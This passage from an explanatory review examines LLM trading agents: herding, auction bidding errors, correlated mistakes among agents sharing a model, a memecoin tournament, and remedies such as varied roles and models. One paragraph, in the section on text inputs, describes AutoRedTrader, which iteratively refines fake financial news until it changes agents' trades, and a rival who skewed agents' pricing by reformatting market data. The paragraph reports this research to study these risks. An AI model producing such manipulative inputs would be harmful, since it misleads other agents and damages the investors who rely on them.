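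This benefit depends on the agents having different information. In a discussion of *Financial Stability Implications of Generative AI* at a Federal Reserve conference, Haoyang Liu of the Dallas Fed asked what would count as private information for an AI agent, since almost everything it can read is public. If two agents buy the same share because they read the same news, neither has copied the other, but *Crowded at the Frontier* (2026) also calls this "herding".

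Liu also suggested that finance professionals who help train the models may have taught them not to herd. This could explain why Llama 3 nearly always followed its signal. It fits the Claude models less well, because they made the same trade on either signal when the price was far from 50, and a model that had only learned to trust its own information would not have done that.

### How well the result has aged

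All four models date from 2024 or early 2025, and the revised paper uses the same four. Liu points out that the human benchmark is also old, as the professionals took part before 2009. No one seems to have published a repeat of the experiment with newer models. The closest support comes from *Your AI, Not Your View*, which Hansen and Lee cite for its finding that language models favour contrarian strategies when they analyse investments. Muntoni, whom they also cite, found that AI agents produced steadier prices than people do, but this depended on the prompt and on how random the models' answers were.

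Newer models may be better at learning from others. In the forecasting market described earlier, Gemini-3-Flash soon began predicting the other agents' forecasts and using them to work out the price. A model that can do this could probably also infer what a run of buys reveals. It would then herd more often when herding is profitable, and make fewer contrarian mistakes when it isn't. Claude 3.7 is weak evidence against this, because it was the most advanced of the four models and still ignored earlier trades.

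### When the crowd speaks in words

Other evidence suggests that agents do copy others. The Fin-Bias study put analysts' share ratings in the prompt and found that models tended to repeat them. In TwinMarket, a simulated stock market whose agents also read and write posts on a social network, beliefs spread from one agent to another. Ren and colleagues contrast TwinMarket with Hansen and Lee's result and note that no one has yet tested in live markets whether agents follow one another.

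Neither finding proves that agents herd in the strict sense of setting aside their own view to follow others. A model that repeats an analyst's rating may have had no view of its own, and repeating the rating may be sensible if the analyst knows something that the rest of the prompt leaves out. To show herding, an experimenter would have to record the model's opinion without the rating, add a rating that disagrees, and check whether the model gives it more weight than analysts' past accuracy justifies. TwinMarket's agents were also designed to behave like human investors, so if beliefs spread among them, this may reflect their assigned roles more than how the same models would trade for a client.

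Still, there are good reasons to expect models to respond more to words than to trades. In Hansen and Lee's market, agents saw the crowd's opinion only as a list of buys and sells. To use it, an agent had to infer each trader's signal, combine those signals and compare the result with the price. Its own signal was easier to use because it came with a stated accuracy of 70 per cent. An analyst's "buy" rating is already a conclusion, so it needs no such inference. It also usually comes without an accuracy figure, so the model has no obvious way to discount it.

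Tuning may add to the difference. A model trained to follow instructions and please users could be inclined to go along with a confident statement in the prompt, whereas a list of past trades contains no request or instruction.

The best evidence for this explanation comes from the version of the experiment in which agents were told when to herd. Three models ignored the crowd completely when they saw only its trades, but followed it almost every time after a sentence in the prompt recommended doing so, apparently even in rounds when the recommendation was wrong. The comparison is imperfect because the sentence came from the experimenters, whom an agent might reasonably trust more than another trader. But the models, signals and market rules were the same in both versions.

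Text from less trustworthy sources can also change trades, though not reliably. Ren and colleagues describe AutoRedTrader, a program that writes fake financial news and refines it according to how the agent reacts. Of the fake items, 69 per cent reached the agent's decision and 27 per cent changed the trade. In another study they review, a rival shifted the agents' pricing by changing how market data was presented, without altering any numbers.

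The risk of imitation therefore probably depends on what the agents can read. Agents that see only prices and trades may copy one another less than people do. If they also read other agents' posts or summaries, one agent can pass its mistake to the next along with an argument for it. *LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (2026) covers such systems, where one model's decision becomes another's input. It notes that in some human experiments, mistaken cascades tended to correct themselves as more people made choices. Hansen and Lee's markets lasted at most 20 rounds and their agents hardly herded, so the results can't show whether a cascade among language models would also correct itself.

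## Bidding in auctions and the winner's curse

Hansen and Lee's agents mostly ignored what other people's trades revealed. That mistake is costly in an auction too, because winning reveals that everyone else was willing to pay less. Auctions are also useful for detecting overbidding, since economists can often calculate the right bid exactly.

### The right bid

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. A bidder who knows what the item is worth to her should bid that amount. Suppose it is worth $30. Bidding $35 changes the result only if the highest rival bid is between $30 and $35, and then she wins at a loss. Bidding $25 changes it only if the highest rival bid is between $25 and $30, and then she misses a profit. She should therefore bid $30 whatever her rivals do and however much she dislikes risk.

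In a first-price auction, the winner pays her own bid, so she has to bid below her value to make a profit. Suppose there are *n* bidders, their values are equally likely to be anywhere between zero and some maximum, and each rival bids the same fraction of her value. The chance of beating one rival is then proportional to the bid *b*, so the expected profit of a bidder with value *v* is proportional to

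(v − b) × b^(n−1).

A bidder's expected profit is highest when she bids b = v(n − 1)/n, where v is her value for the item and n is the number of bidders. This is two-thirds of her value with three bidders and nine-tenths with ten. The formula assumes that bidders are risk-neutral, meaning they care only about average profit. A risk-averse bidder bids more, giving up some profit for a better chance of winning.

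In a common-value auction, the item is worth the same to everyone, but nobody knows how much. A bidder usually needs to bid below her own estimate, even under second-price rules.

### The winner's curse

Suppose five companies bid for an oil field. Each company's estimate is wrong by an independent amount, equally likely to be anywhere between −$20 million and +$20 million. The estimates are right on average, but the company with the most optimistic one tends to win. When errors are spread evenly between −ε and +ε, the highest of *n* errors averages

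ε × (n − 1) / (n + 1).

With five bidders, the highest estimate is on average 20 × 4/6 = $13.3 million too high, so the winner of a first-price auction overpays by that much on average if everyone bids their full estimate. With ten bidders, the average overpayment rises to $16.4 million. Second-price rules reduce it to $6.7 million with five bidders, because the winner pays the second-highest estimate. According to *Cursed yet Satisfied Agents* (2021), researchers have documented this "winner's curse" in bidding for mineral rights, book rights and baseball players, among other things.

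Now suppose all five companies use agents that run on the same model and make the same error. They all submit the same bid, so the winner is no more optimistic than the losers. The shared error is as likely to be negative as positive, so the average overpayment falls to zero.

Individual prices can still be badly wrong. The winner overpays by more than $10 million in a quarter of auctions, and in another quarter the seller gets at least $10 million too little. Rival bids don't correct an error that every agent shares. In an auction with rising prices, a bidder who sees others drop out early learns that her estimate is probably too high. When every agent has made the same mistake, nobody drops out early, and the fact that the others keep bidding seems to confirm the estimate. Second-price rules don't help either, because the second-highest bid contains the same error.

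If four of the companies share a model and the fifth makes its own estimate, the auction has only two independent estimates, and the average overpayment is $6.7 million.

*Do Language Models Deceive?* gives a possible example of a shared error. In simulated art auctions, several leading models recognised masterpieces but valued them very low when the record of past ownership was missing. If every bidder used such an agent, a masterpiece could sell for almost nothing.

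### When bidders know their values

Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Bidders Preserve the Mechanism-Level Orderings of Human Bidders*, tested five models in auctions where each bidder knew what the item was worth to it. In each auction, three bidders ran on the same model, and their values were drawn at random between $0 and $49. The prompt told them to maximise expected profit, and each could bid only once.

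In the table, the average error is the typical gap between the actual and the right bid, as a percentage of the average right bid. The other columns show how many of the wrong bids (those more than 2 per cent off) were too high.

| Bidders | First-price: average error (%) | First-price: wrong bids that were too high (%) | Second-price: average error (%) | Second-price: wrong bids that were too high (%) |
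|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 24.8 | 68 | 5.6 | 92 |
| GPT-4o | 27.6 | 86 | 8.7 | 19 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 24.1 | 98 | 9.7 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 27.1 | 90 | 3.0 | 0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 38.2 | 18 | 54.9 | 6 |
| GPT-5-mini | 0.1 | – | 0.2 | – |

The human figures are reconstructed from published summaries of older experiments, and the first-price one is doubtful. With five bidders, as in the human experiment, people would average an error of 25 per cent if they bid their full value and so gained nothing by winning. But the paper's own fitted model puts 75 per cent of those bids near the right level. The second-price result is more reliable. In that experiment, 67 per cent of people's bids were above their value and 6 per cent were below it.

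People therefore tend to overbid in second-price auctions, while most of the models that made mistakes underbid. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash overbid under one rule and underbid under the other, which looks odd until you compare the bids themselves. Zhu, Shah and Parkes (2026), in *Engineering Simplicity*, report what GPT-4o bid under three payment rules, again with three bidders:

| The winner pays | Right bid (% of value) | GPT-4o's average bid (% of value) |
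|---|---|---|
| Her own bid | 67 | 82 |
| The second-highest bid | 100 | 88 |
| The third-highest bid | 200 | 88 |

GPT-4o bid slightly below its value regardless of the auction's rules. Those bids were too high for a first-price auction and too low for the others, so neither "overbidder" nor "underbidder" describes the model well.

### Misread rules, caution and confidence

The most likely explanation for these second-price errors is that the models misread the payment rule. Across the four models that Zhu, Shah and Parkes tested, the most common plan was to bid just below value to keep a profit margin, which makes sense only if the winner pays its own bid. Overconfidence can't explain the errors, because the bidders were given their values and had nothing to estimate. Risk aversion can't justify them either, since bidding your value never loses money.

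Changes to the prompt support this explanation. On average, the four models' second-price bids were $3.20 away from their values. Telling them that the bid determines whether they win, not what they pay, reduced the error to $1.95. Explaining what happens after a winning bid and after a losing one reduced it to $1.29. Neither reduction quite reaches the usual significance threshold after correction for all twenty prompts in the study.

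Switching to a clock auction also helped. In this format, the price rises step by step and each agent only has to say whether it will stay in. Gemma 3 27B underbid by an average of $5.30 with sealed bids, but only $0.30 in the clock auction.

Telling the agents to be risk-averse made them bid even lower, which raised the average error to $4.71. A lower bid gives no protection here, so this caution probably comes from the same misreading. A prompt to seek risk made Claude 3.5 Haiku overbid by $8.40 on average but affected the other models less. Prompts about risk can change bids, but that doesn't show that an attitude to risk caused the original errors.

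Newer models mostly bid correctly. Under the standard description, GPT-5, GPT-5 mini, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bid an average of three cents away from their values. Zhu, Shah and Parkes then reworded the rule, telling bidders that the highest rival bid would set their "price to win". Claude Sonnet 5's average error rose from zero to $8.70, because it often misread the rules as those of a first-price auction, derived the formula for that format and bid two-thirds of its value. The rewording did not affect the two GPT-5 models.

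First-price auctions are harder to interpret because risk aversion and a failure to bid far enough below value both lead to high bids. The wording of the prompt also affects bids. *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024) tested two prompts in first-price auctions with two bidders. The agents bid well below their values when reminded that lower bids mean lower payments, and close to their full values when reminded that higher bids are more likely to win.

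In *Budget, Readout or Reasoning?*, Khaleti, Tavakoli and colleagues (2026) removed another possible cause, misjudging the chance of winning, by giving six small reasoning models a value, a menu of five or seven bids, and the chance of winning with each. The chances came from old eBay sales of Palm Pilots, Xboxes and Cartier watches. The winner paid its own bid, so the models only had to multiply the profit from each bid by its chance of winning and choose the bid with the highest result.

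When the experimenters stopped the reasoning after 768 tokens (word fragments), the wrong answers cost between 7 and 17 per cent of the profit that a bidder who calculated correctly would have earned. These answers tended towards the highest bid on the menu, wherever it appeared in the list. In most of the costly mistakes, the model had written down the value of the best bid before choosing another, so arithmetic was rarely the problem.

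Risk aversion would also lead to high bids, but it should not disappear when the model has longer to reason. When five of the models could reason for up to 4,096 tokens, they recovered 91 to 100 per cent of the improvement that the calculator gave over answering without reasoning. Most of this overbidding therefore came from cutting the reasoning short, which an agent's owner can easily avoid.

### When nobody knows the value

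There is much less evidence on common-value auctions, where overconfidence could matter most. Human bidders do badly in these auctions. *Cursed Rationalizability* (2026) describes a 1997 experiment by Christopher Avery and John Kagel in which two people each saw a number between 1 and 4. They then bid in a second-price auction for an item worth the sum of the two numbers. A naive bidder bids her own number plus 2.5, the average of the other number. But if she only just wins, the other bidder probably has about the same number, so she should bid twice her own.

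| Own number | Naive bid | Right bid | Experienced bidders' average bid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.5 | 2.0 | 3.3 |
| 2.5 | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 4 | 6.5 | 8.0 | 7.4 |

Even experienced bidders with low numbers bid far too much. They may make other mistakes besides ignoring what a win reveals, since *The Common Probability Auction Puzzle* (2022) found that people in its common-value auctions tended to bid even more than the naive amount.

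The most detailed results for a language model come from Shah and colleagues, who varied the number of GPT-4o agents in each auction. The item was worth between $20 and $29, and each agent received an estimate with an independent error of up to $20 either way. The table compares the winner's average profit with the average profit if every agent had bid its full estimate, which is calculated from the formula above and its second-price equivalent.

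| Bidders | First-price: full-estimate bids | First-price: GPT-4o | Second-price: full-estimate bids | Second-price: GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | −$12.00 | −$2.54 | −$4.00 | +$1.30 |
| 5 | −$13.30 | −$4.40 | −$6.70 | +$0.07 |
| 6 | −$14.30 | −$5.46 | −$8.60 | −$2.82 |
| 7 | −$15.00 | −$5.55 | −$10.00 | −$2.83 |

GPT-4o avoided most of the loss it would have made by bidding its full estimate, but it still lost money in every first-price setting. With seven bidders, no winner made a profit. In a well-known human experiment, losses also grew with the number of bidders, from $1.68 with four to $3.68 with seven, although these amounts aren't directly comparable with GPT-4o's.

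However, this may not be the usual winner's curse, in which bidders fail to consider what winning reveals about the item's value. The item was worth $24.50 on average, so a loss of $5.55 means that the average winner among seven paid about $30, more than the item could be worth. If the agents knew the range of values, they could have avoided any loss by ignoring their estimates and never bidding more than $20. Their mistake would then be failing to use what they already knew about the item.

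All five models made larger bidding errors in first-price than in second-price common-value auctions, as people do. GPT-5-mini bid almost perfectly when it knew what the item was worth to it, but in common-value auctions its average error was 30 per cent in the first-price format and 15 per cent in the second-price format. These scores are hard to interpret because the paper's formula for the right bid applies only when the range of possible values is much wider than the errors in bidders' estimates of the value. Here the range was $9 wide, and the estimates could be wrong by as much as $20.

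*How LLMs Reshape Equilibrium* also found a winner's curse in common-value auctions, where ChatGPT and DeepSeek agents bid against simulated opponents. The agents bid somewhat below their estimates, but not far enough below when the estimates were high. Seeing the results of earlier auctions reduced the problem. By contrast, Shah and colleagues found no sign of learning when GPT-4o played 15 rounds with known values. Its average first-price error was 25.2 per cent in both the first five rounds and the last five. The results may differ because overpaying in a common-value auction produces a visible loss, while a bidder who knows the value and wins a first-price auction with too high a bid still makes a smaller profit.

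These common-value results can't distinguish overconfidence from other causes of overbidding. An agent may bid too much because it trusts its estimate too much, because it ignores what winning reveals, or because it misreads the payment rule. An experimenter could ask each agent what it thinks the item is worth, and what it would think if it learned that every other bidder had a lower estimate. If the second answer is no lower than the first, the agent is ignoring what winning reveals. If it is lower but the agent still overbids, the overbidding has another cause.

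In an early experiment, *Put Your Money Where Your Mouth Is*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2023) introduced AucArena, in which three bidders competed for ten items in a series of auctions with rising prices. Every bidder's estimate was 10 per cent too high, so each valued a $10,000 item at $11,000. The experimenters intended this to produce a winner's curse, but the losers had overestimated by the same amount, so winning was not evidence of a larger error.

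The agents had a fixed budget of $20,000 or $40,000, and the software rejected any bid above it. GPT-4 made invalid bids or bookkeeping mistakes in only 0.21 per cent of its actions, and it ranked above the other language models. But a simple program that raised the price by the minimum amount, up to a fixed limit for each item, beat most of the models in most settings.

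## Why agents on the same base model make the same mistakes

In the oil-field example, the five companies' agents all made the same error, so the companies had only one estimate between them. Real agents' errors usually overlap only partly, even on one base model, because a model's output is partly random and each agent has its own notes and holdings. A statistical formula converts that overlap into the number of independent estimates that would be equivalent to the group's.

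### The effective number of forecasters

Suppose N agents forecast the same quantity. Their errors average zero, each agent's error has variance σ² (its average squared size), and any two agents' errors have a correlation of r. If r is 0, one agent's error tells you nothing about another's. If r is 1, the errors are identical. The average of all N errors then has the variance

[Nσ² + N(N − 1)rσ²] / N² = σ² × [1 + (N − 1)r] / N.

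The average error of M independent forecasters has the variance σ²/M. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of forecasters, meaning how many independent forecasters would carry as much information as the group:

M = N / [1 + (N − 1)r]

Ten agents with an error correlation of 0.70 are equivalent to 10 / 7.3, or about 1.4, independent forecasters. As the number of agents (N) grows, the equivalent number of independent forecasters (M) approaches 1/r, where r is the error correlation, but never exceeds it. With a correlation of 0.70, that limit is about 1.43, however many agents are added.

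| Error correlation | 2 agents | 10 agents | 100 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 10.0 | 100.0 | none |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 5.3 | 9.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.4 | 1.4 | 2.2 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.7 | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

*Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) traces the formula to Leslie Kish's 1965 work on survey sampling. Pollsters have the same problem, since they learn less about an election from ten members of one household than from ten strangers.

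The same algebra applies to trades. The variance of the average error can also be written as

rσ² + (1 − r)σ²/N.

Adding agents averages out the independent part of their errors but not the shared part. If any two agents' errors have correlation r, the variance of the average error therefore cannot fall below r times that of a single agent. For example, if each agent's order is typically 100 shares too large or too small, the combined order of 1,000 agents with independent errors is typically off by about 3,200 shares. With a correlation of 0.70, it is typically off by about 84,000.

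The formula leaves out any error that every agent makes every time. If all the agents always forecast five points too high, their average forecast is also five points too high, however many agents there are.

### A prediction market of Llama agents

*Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets* (Begin, Gho and colleagues, 2026) measured this correlation in a simulated prediction market. Most of the agents ran on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024. The questions came from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and each had one right and one wrong answer.

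An automated market maker sold shares in both answers and raised an answer's price as agents bought its shares. Each agent started with $100, and the agents traded in random order in each of three rounds per question. On its turn, an agent saw the current prices, chose an answer and stated its confidence. If its confidence exceeded the price, the software spent a share of the agent's money equal to the difference. For example, an agent that was 95 per cent sure of an answer priced at 50 cents spent 45 per cent of its money, which pushed the price to 68 cents. Agents kept their winnings from one question to the next, so those with better records could bet more.

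The agents' errors had a correlation of 0.70. On most questions, nearly all of them were right or nearly all were wrong. In a separate experiment, Begin and colleagues varied the number of agents:

| Agents | Accuracy (%) | Error correlation | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70.2 | – | 1.00 |
| 5 | 67.6 | 0.64 | 1.41 |
| 10 | 68.0 | 0.66 | 1.45 |
| 20 | 66.0 | 0.68 | 1.43 |
| 40 | 69.6 | 0.67 | 1.48 |

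Going from 5 to 40 agents brought no clear gain in accuracy. In the main experiment, the ten-agent market was right 67.6 per cent of the time, compared with 70.2 per cent for one agent. That gap is well within the market's margin of error of 5.2 points, though Begin and colleagues describe it as a failure to match a single agent. The paper also gives exactly the same result for a market with one saboteur among the ten agents, so one of the two results may be mislabelled. A third run with ten honest agents scored 70.4 per cent. Overall, the market seems to have done about as well as one agent.

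Correlated errors explain why extra agents add little, but the market's rules may also have held the group back, because one late bet can outweigh three earlier ones. Suppose three agents in a row are 95 per cent sure of the first answer and push its price to 80 cents. A fourth agent, equally sure of the second answer, sees that answer priced at 20 cents, spends 75 per cent of its money on it and raises the price to 62 cents. When ten Llama agents debated the questions instead of trading, they were right 74.0 per cent of the time, even though one of them was arguing for the wrong answer. Copies of one model can apparently gain a little from one another, though the debaters also had a different prompt.

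### Consistency and imitation

Imitation doesn't explain most of the correlation, though some agents in this market may have followed the price, which they could see. Llama agents that answered alone, with no price to follow, still had an error correlation of 0.59 in one set of runs and 0.65 in another.

When copies of a model answer separately, the correlation measures how consistent the model is. If a model always gets the same 70 per cent of questions right and the other 30 per cent wrong, its copies have a correlation of 1, and a majority vote among a hundred of them is no more accurate than a single copy. If it instead has a 70 per cent chance of being right on every question, the correlation is 0, and the same vote would almost always be right. Llama is closer to the first model. On a question where it usually answers with the misconception, adding copies makes a wrong majority more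 likely.

### How preference tuning affects the correlation

Begin and colleagues traced much of this consistency to preference tuning, which trains a model on pairs of answers to make the preferred one more likely and the rejected one less likely. They tested one method, direct preference optimization (DPO), by comparing three pairs of checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at successive stages of training. Two pairs came from Tulu 3, a model family from the research institute AllenAI, and one came from a group at Princeton. The earlier checkpoint in each pair had already been trained on examples of good answers.

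| Model | Correlation before DPO | Correlation after DPO | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B | 0.56 | 0.80 | 64.4 | 66.7 |
| Tulu 3 70B | 0.47 | 0.75 | 67.9 | 78.1 |
| Princeton's Llama 3 8B | 0.18 | 0.64 | 54.3 | 58.8 |

The Princeton result probably exaggerates the effect, because its first checkpoint did little better than guessing, and guesses are uncorrelated. The Tulu results are more convincing. A further stage of training, which rewarded answers that software could check, raised the smaller Tulu model's correlation by only another 0.03.

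This is good evidence that preference tuning makes copies of a model agree with one another more. It fits the earlier finding that tuning makes models overconfident, since a model that puts nearly all its probability on one answer will be both confident and consistent. But Begin and colleagues did not test whether tuning makes *different* models more alike, so their warning about markets of better-aligned models applies only where one model dominates.

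Higher correlation can also come with better forecasts. Suppose a very large group uses the share of agents choosing each answer as its probability. If e is the share of answers that a single agent gets wrong, the group's Brier score is

r × e(1 − e) + e².

By this measure, tuning would have made a large group of the smaller Tulu agents worse, raising the score from 0.25 to 0.29. It would have improved a group of the larger agents, lowering the score from 0.20 to 0.18, because it made each agent much more accurate.

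It is unclear how far any of these numbers carry over to trading. The largest model had 70 billion parameters, and the agents nearly always reported 90 to 100 per cent confidence. TruthfulQA probably raises the correlation, because its questions target false beliefs that many models learned from similar text, whereas a question about next month's inflation has no popular wrong answer for them to have learned.

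### Different models, similar errors

Switching to another company's model reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it. Begin and colleagues tested four small models and found an average correlation of 0.68 between copies of the same model, ranging from 0.59 for Llama to 0.83 for Mistral. The average between different models was 0.40.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025), a much larger study, also found shared errors. It compared more than 350 models, mostly on multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on the Helm leaderboard, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. On Hugging Face's leaderboard, the figures were 42 per cent and about 13 per cent.

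Models agreed more often when they came from the same company, had the same architecture or were more accurate. On Helm, agreement was about 2 percentage points higher for pairs from the same company, and more than 13 points higher for pairs in which both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average. *Trading Agents or Market Crashers?* (Wang and Saxena, 2026) cites a similar result from *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems* (2026), in which more capable models acted more alike in simulated trading.

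Kim and colleagues suggest that new models may be converging. Alternatively, good models may no longer miss the easy questions. The questions they still miss may have an especially tempting wrong answer or a mistake in the answer key, in which case careful people would be marked wrong for the same answers. A comparison with random guessing can't rule this out.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.77 between different models' errors in forecasting real events, which would make three models worth about 1.2 independent forecasters. But this correlation includes bad luck that nobody could have foreseen. Two people who give every coin toss a 50 per cent chance of heads have perfectly correlated errors, although neither has made a mistake. Luck doesn't account for all of the models' error, since the best model had a Brier score of 0.161 and the human forecasters scored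 0.084 (lower is better).

Yang and colleagues found that models often gave very different probabilities for Kalshi events after reading the same news and prices. The versions of GPT-5 gave similar probabilities, but Llama 4 Maverick and Llama 4 Scout differed more than almost any other pair, despite belonging to the same family. Different forecasts can still be wrong in the same direction. If one model gives an event a 70 per cent chance, another gives it 90, and it doesn't happen, both forecasts were too high.

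The most direct evidence on share prices comes from McClellan's *AI and Financial Fragility* (2025). She asked eight models from the United States, Canada, France and China to predict the prices of nine companies' shares and two index funds, from one day to one year ahead. For every pair of models, the forecasts tended to move in the same direction. The weakest average correlation was 0.27, between Claude and Mistral, and agreement was strongest for next-day forecasts.

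This is weaker evidence of shared mistakes than it seems. Every prompt included the share's previous price, and a sensible forecast of the next day's price is very close to it. If the correlations are between predicted prices, as McClellan's formula suggests, any two models that stay near the previous price will appear to agree almost perfectly. She also measured agreement but not accuracy, so the results can't show whether the models made the same mistakes or all forecast sensibly.

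### Thousands of accounts on one model

The largest record of same-model agents trading real money comes from DX Terminal Pro, a tournament that DX Research Group ran from 26 February to 18 March 2026. *Operating-Layer Controls for Onchain Language-Model Agents Under Real Capital* (Barton, Constantakis and colleagues, 2026) describes the tournament. Users put cryptocurrency into 3,505 accounts, each with its own agent. The agents traded 12 memecoins, which are tokens whose prices depend almost entirely on their popularity. Every agent used the same model, Qwen3-235B, and the same prompt template. About every five minutes, each agent had to buy, sell or do nothing. Users had the same five sliders and written strategies as in the later DXAP fleet, but could not choose the trades.

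On 1 March, 1,544 of the 3,454 active agents bought a token called FEET within a single hour, which chance can't explain. The tournament produced about 300,000 transactions. If half were purchases, the average token had about 25 buyers an hour, so FEET had roughly 60 times the average.

The other evidence of crowding is weaker. Barton and colleagues counted 3,878 waves of selling, in which at least ten accounts sold the same token within ten minutes, but the agents traded so much that many such waves would have happened by chance. Random timing alone would produce about 370 waves if half of the transactions were sales spread evenly over 12 tokens, and more than 5,000 if those sales were concentrated in six. The largest wave is harder to explain by chance, because it had 438 sales of one token, typically 9.5 seconds apart.

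In a later paper, Barton and colleagues report that portfolios also grew more alike. They divided the number of tokens that two accounts both held by the number that at least one of them held. The average rose from 0.30 to 0.47 over the tournament. But the tournament periodically eliminated the token with the lowest market value, which left fewer to choose from. If two agents each pick four tokens at random, this measure averages 0.22 with 12 tokens available and 0.36 with eight. That is a similar proportional rise, with no change in how the agents choose.

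The same problem affects the tournament operators' evidence of variety among the agents. They stress that 92.9 per cent of trades took place in five-minute periods when some agents were buying a token and others were selling it. A period with hundreds of purchases and one sale would count, so the figure is weak evidence of how evenly the agents were divided.

Only 16 per cent of accounts made a profit, and the typical account ended with about half of what its user had put in.

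### Whether the model was to blame

The agents shared a model, a prompt, a market and a fee, and Barton and colleagues say they cannot isolate one cause of the crowding. The agents could not message one another, but they all read the same market data. Each purchase of FEET raised the price and volume that the next agents saw. People, or agents on many different models, might also have bought FEET as its price and volume rose.

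Other experiments confirm that agents can act alike because of what they read. In Song's *Information Homogenization Induces Herding in Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agent Markets*, agents traded cryptocurrency in a simulation, with identical market data and without communicating. The average correlation between their actions was 0.04 when they had no documents in common and 0.41 when they all read the same documents. Wang and Saxena also cite a test in Apte's *Do LLM Trading Agents Herd?* (2026), in which giving agents the same prompt concentrated their actions.

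In trial runs before DX Terminal Pro, moving one sentence in the prompt changed how many agents behaved. When the eighth paragraph of the prompt stated the fee of 2.3 per cent per trade, 3 per cent of the agents' written reasons mentioned it. When the developers moved the sentence to the first paragraph, 74 per cent did. Many agents then did nothing because of the fee, although the tokens often moved by 10 to 50 per cent a day.

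The clearest shared mistake in those trials involved a token called DOGPANTS. It was about to be eliminated under the rules, and its price crashed. Holders were due compensation, so keeping the token could be better than selling, but the agents placed 4,938 sell orders within three hours. The prompt had mentioned the crash before the compensation. After the developers rewrote the prompt to explain the compensation first, the share of their money that the affected agents had invested rose from 42.9 to 78.0 per cent.

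A shared misreading needs both a shared text and agents that misread it in the same way, so this mistake can't be attributed to the prompt alone. A different model might have read the same badly ordered text and still noticed the compensation. There may be no meaningful way to say what percentage of the mistake came from the prompt and what percentage from the model.

Some errors seem to come from the models themselves. In a separate test, DX Research Group took real trading situations and swapped the tokens' names while leaving the market data unchanged. The models chose tokens named after animals more often than others, even when their written reasons cited only the data. Claude, GPT, Grok and Qwen all showed similar patterns. This test is better evidence of a shared flaw than the FEET rush because only the names changed.

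Fees are a less likely source of mistakes, but they could affect timing. At 2.3 per cent each way, a token had to rise by about 4.8 per cent before a buyer could sell without a loss. Agents that wait for a large enough move will tend to act together when one happens, though nobody has tested this.

Agents that share a model can still make different trades. The slider for trading activity changed the share of decisions that were trades from 2.8 to 16.8 per cent, and the one for trade size changed the typical purchase from about 2 to 95 per cent of the available money. In the DXAP fleet's replay tests, Qwen models usually made a different choice when given the same situation again.

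DX Research Group saved every prompt and response, so it could investigate what caused the FEET rush. It could give the prompts from that hour to several other models and count how many would also have bought, then repeat the test without the recent price and volume. If the other models bought just as often but stopped when those figures were removed, the shared data would be the better explanation. If only Qwen bought, the better explanation would be the model itself.

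### Making agents less alike

The simplest remedy is to raise the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are. In Begin and colleagues' tests, raising it from 0.3 to 1.0 lowered Llama's error correlation from 0.85 to 0.54, while accuracy fell only from 71.2 to 69.3 per cent. At 1.5, the correlation fell to 0.21 and ten agents were worth 3.4 independent ones, but accuracy dropped to 61.9 per cent. Making agents more independent is no use if each one becomes less accurate, since even agents that guess at random are independent.

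Begin and colleagues also gave ten agents different temperatures, or different roles such as sceptic or subject expert:

| Ten Llama agents | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All the same | 0.60 | 1.6 | 70.4 |
| Different temperatures | 0.45 | 2.0 | 66.0 |
| Different roles | 0.44 | 2.1 | 73.2 |

Assigning roles looks like the best option, since it reduced the correlation without any sign of lower accuracy. Accuracy improved, though that could be chance. Roles are also easy to add, because they require only a change of prompt.

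Mixing models produced the lowest correlation, 0.40, and Begin and colleagues calculate that a mix of Llama and Qwen agents is equivalent to about 2.2 independent forecasters. That calculation seems to count only pairs of agents on different models. In a group with five agents on each model, nearly half of the pairs share a model, so the average correlation is about 0.49 and the group is equivalent to about 1.9 forecasters. Ten agents would reach 2.2 only if each ran on a different model. Even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to no more than 1/0.40, or 2.5, forecasters.

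Using different models helps only if the models are also accurate. On 113 questions from a forecasting tournament, *Diversity is the Strength of the AI Crowd* (2026) found that the gains came from combining forecasters that were both accurate and weakly correlated. Even with different models, a lot of agreement can remain. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers that each picked a language model at random and interviewed the quarter of applicants that the model ranked highest. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews, compared with 0.3 per cent if the rankings had been independent. Some of these applicants were presumably unsuited to the job, so not all of the agreement was a mistake.

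Builders of trading agents have used little of the available variety in base models. Of the 15 academic designs that Wang and Saxena reviewed, 12 used the same family of models.

An owner who wants to keep one model can instead give each agent different information. *Diverse Evidence, Better Forecasts* (2026) divides the evidence on a question among agents with the same model and prompt. In its simplified mathematical model, any split makes the agents' errors partly independent, so averaging their forecasts cancels some of the error. The benefit is smaller if the language model misreads different documents in the same way. The agents also need some evidence in common, or they can't understand one another's arguments.

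Splitting the evidence would not remove a preference for tokens named after animals, because that preference doesn't depend on which documents an agent reads. Changing models might not help either, since all four model families that DX Research Group tested had a similar preference. The owner could hide the names, as researchers do to stop models from recalling past prices, but only after someone discovered the preference.

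## What correlated trading does to a market

When trading agents make the same mistake, their owners lose money. If enough agents trade on it at once, their orders also move the price, which affects everyone who holds the asset.

### Correcting the price and everything else

*Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, by Jillian Ross and colleagues at MIT and Harvard, splits every trade into two parts. The corrective part pushes the price towards fundamental value, and the remainder is whatever the gap between price and value doesn't explain:

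a = λG + r

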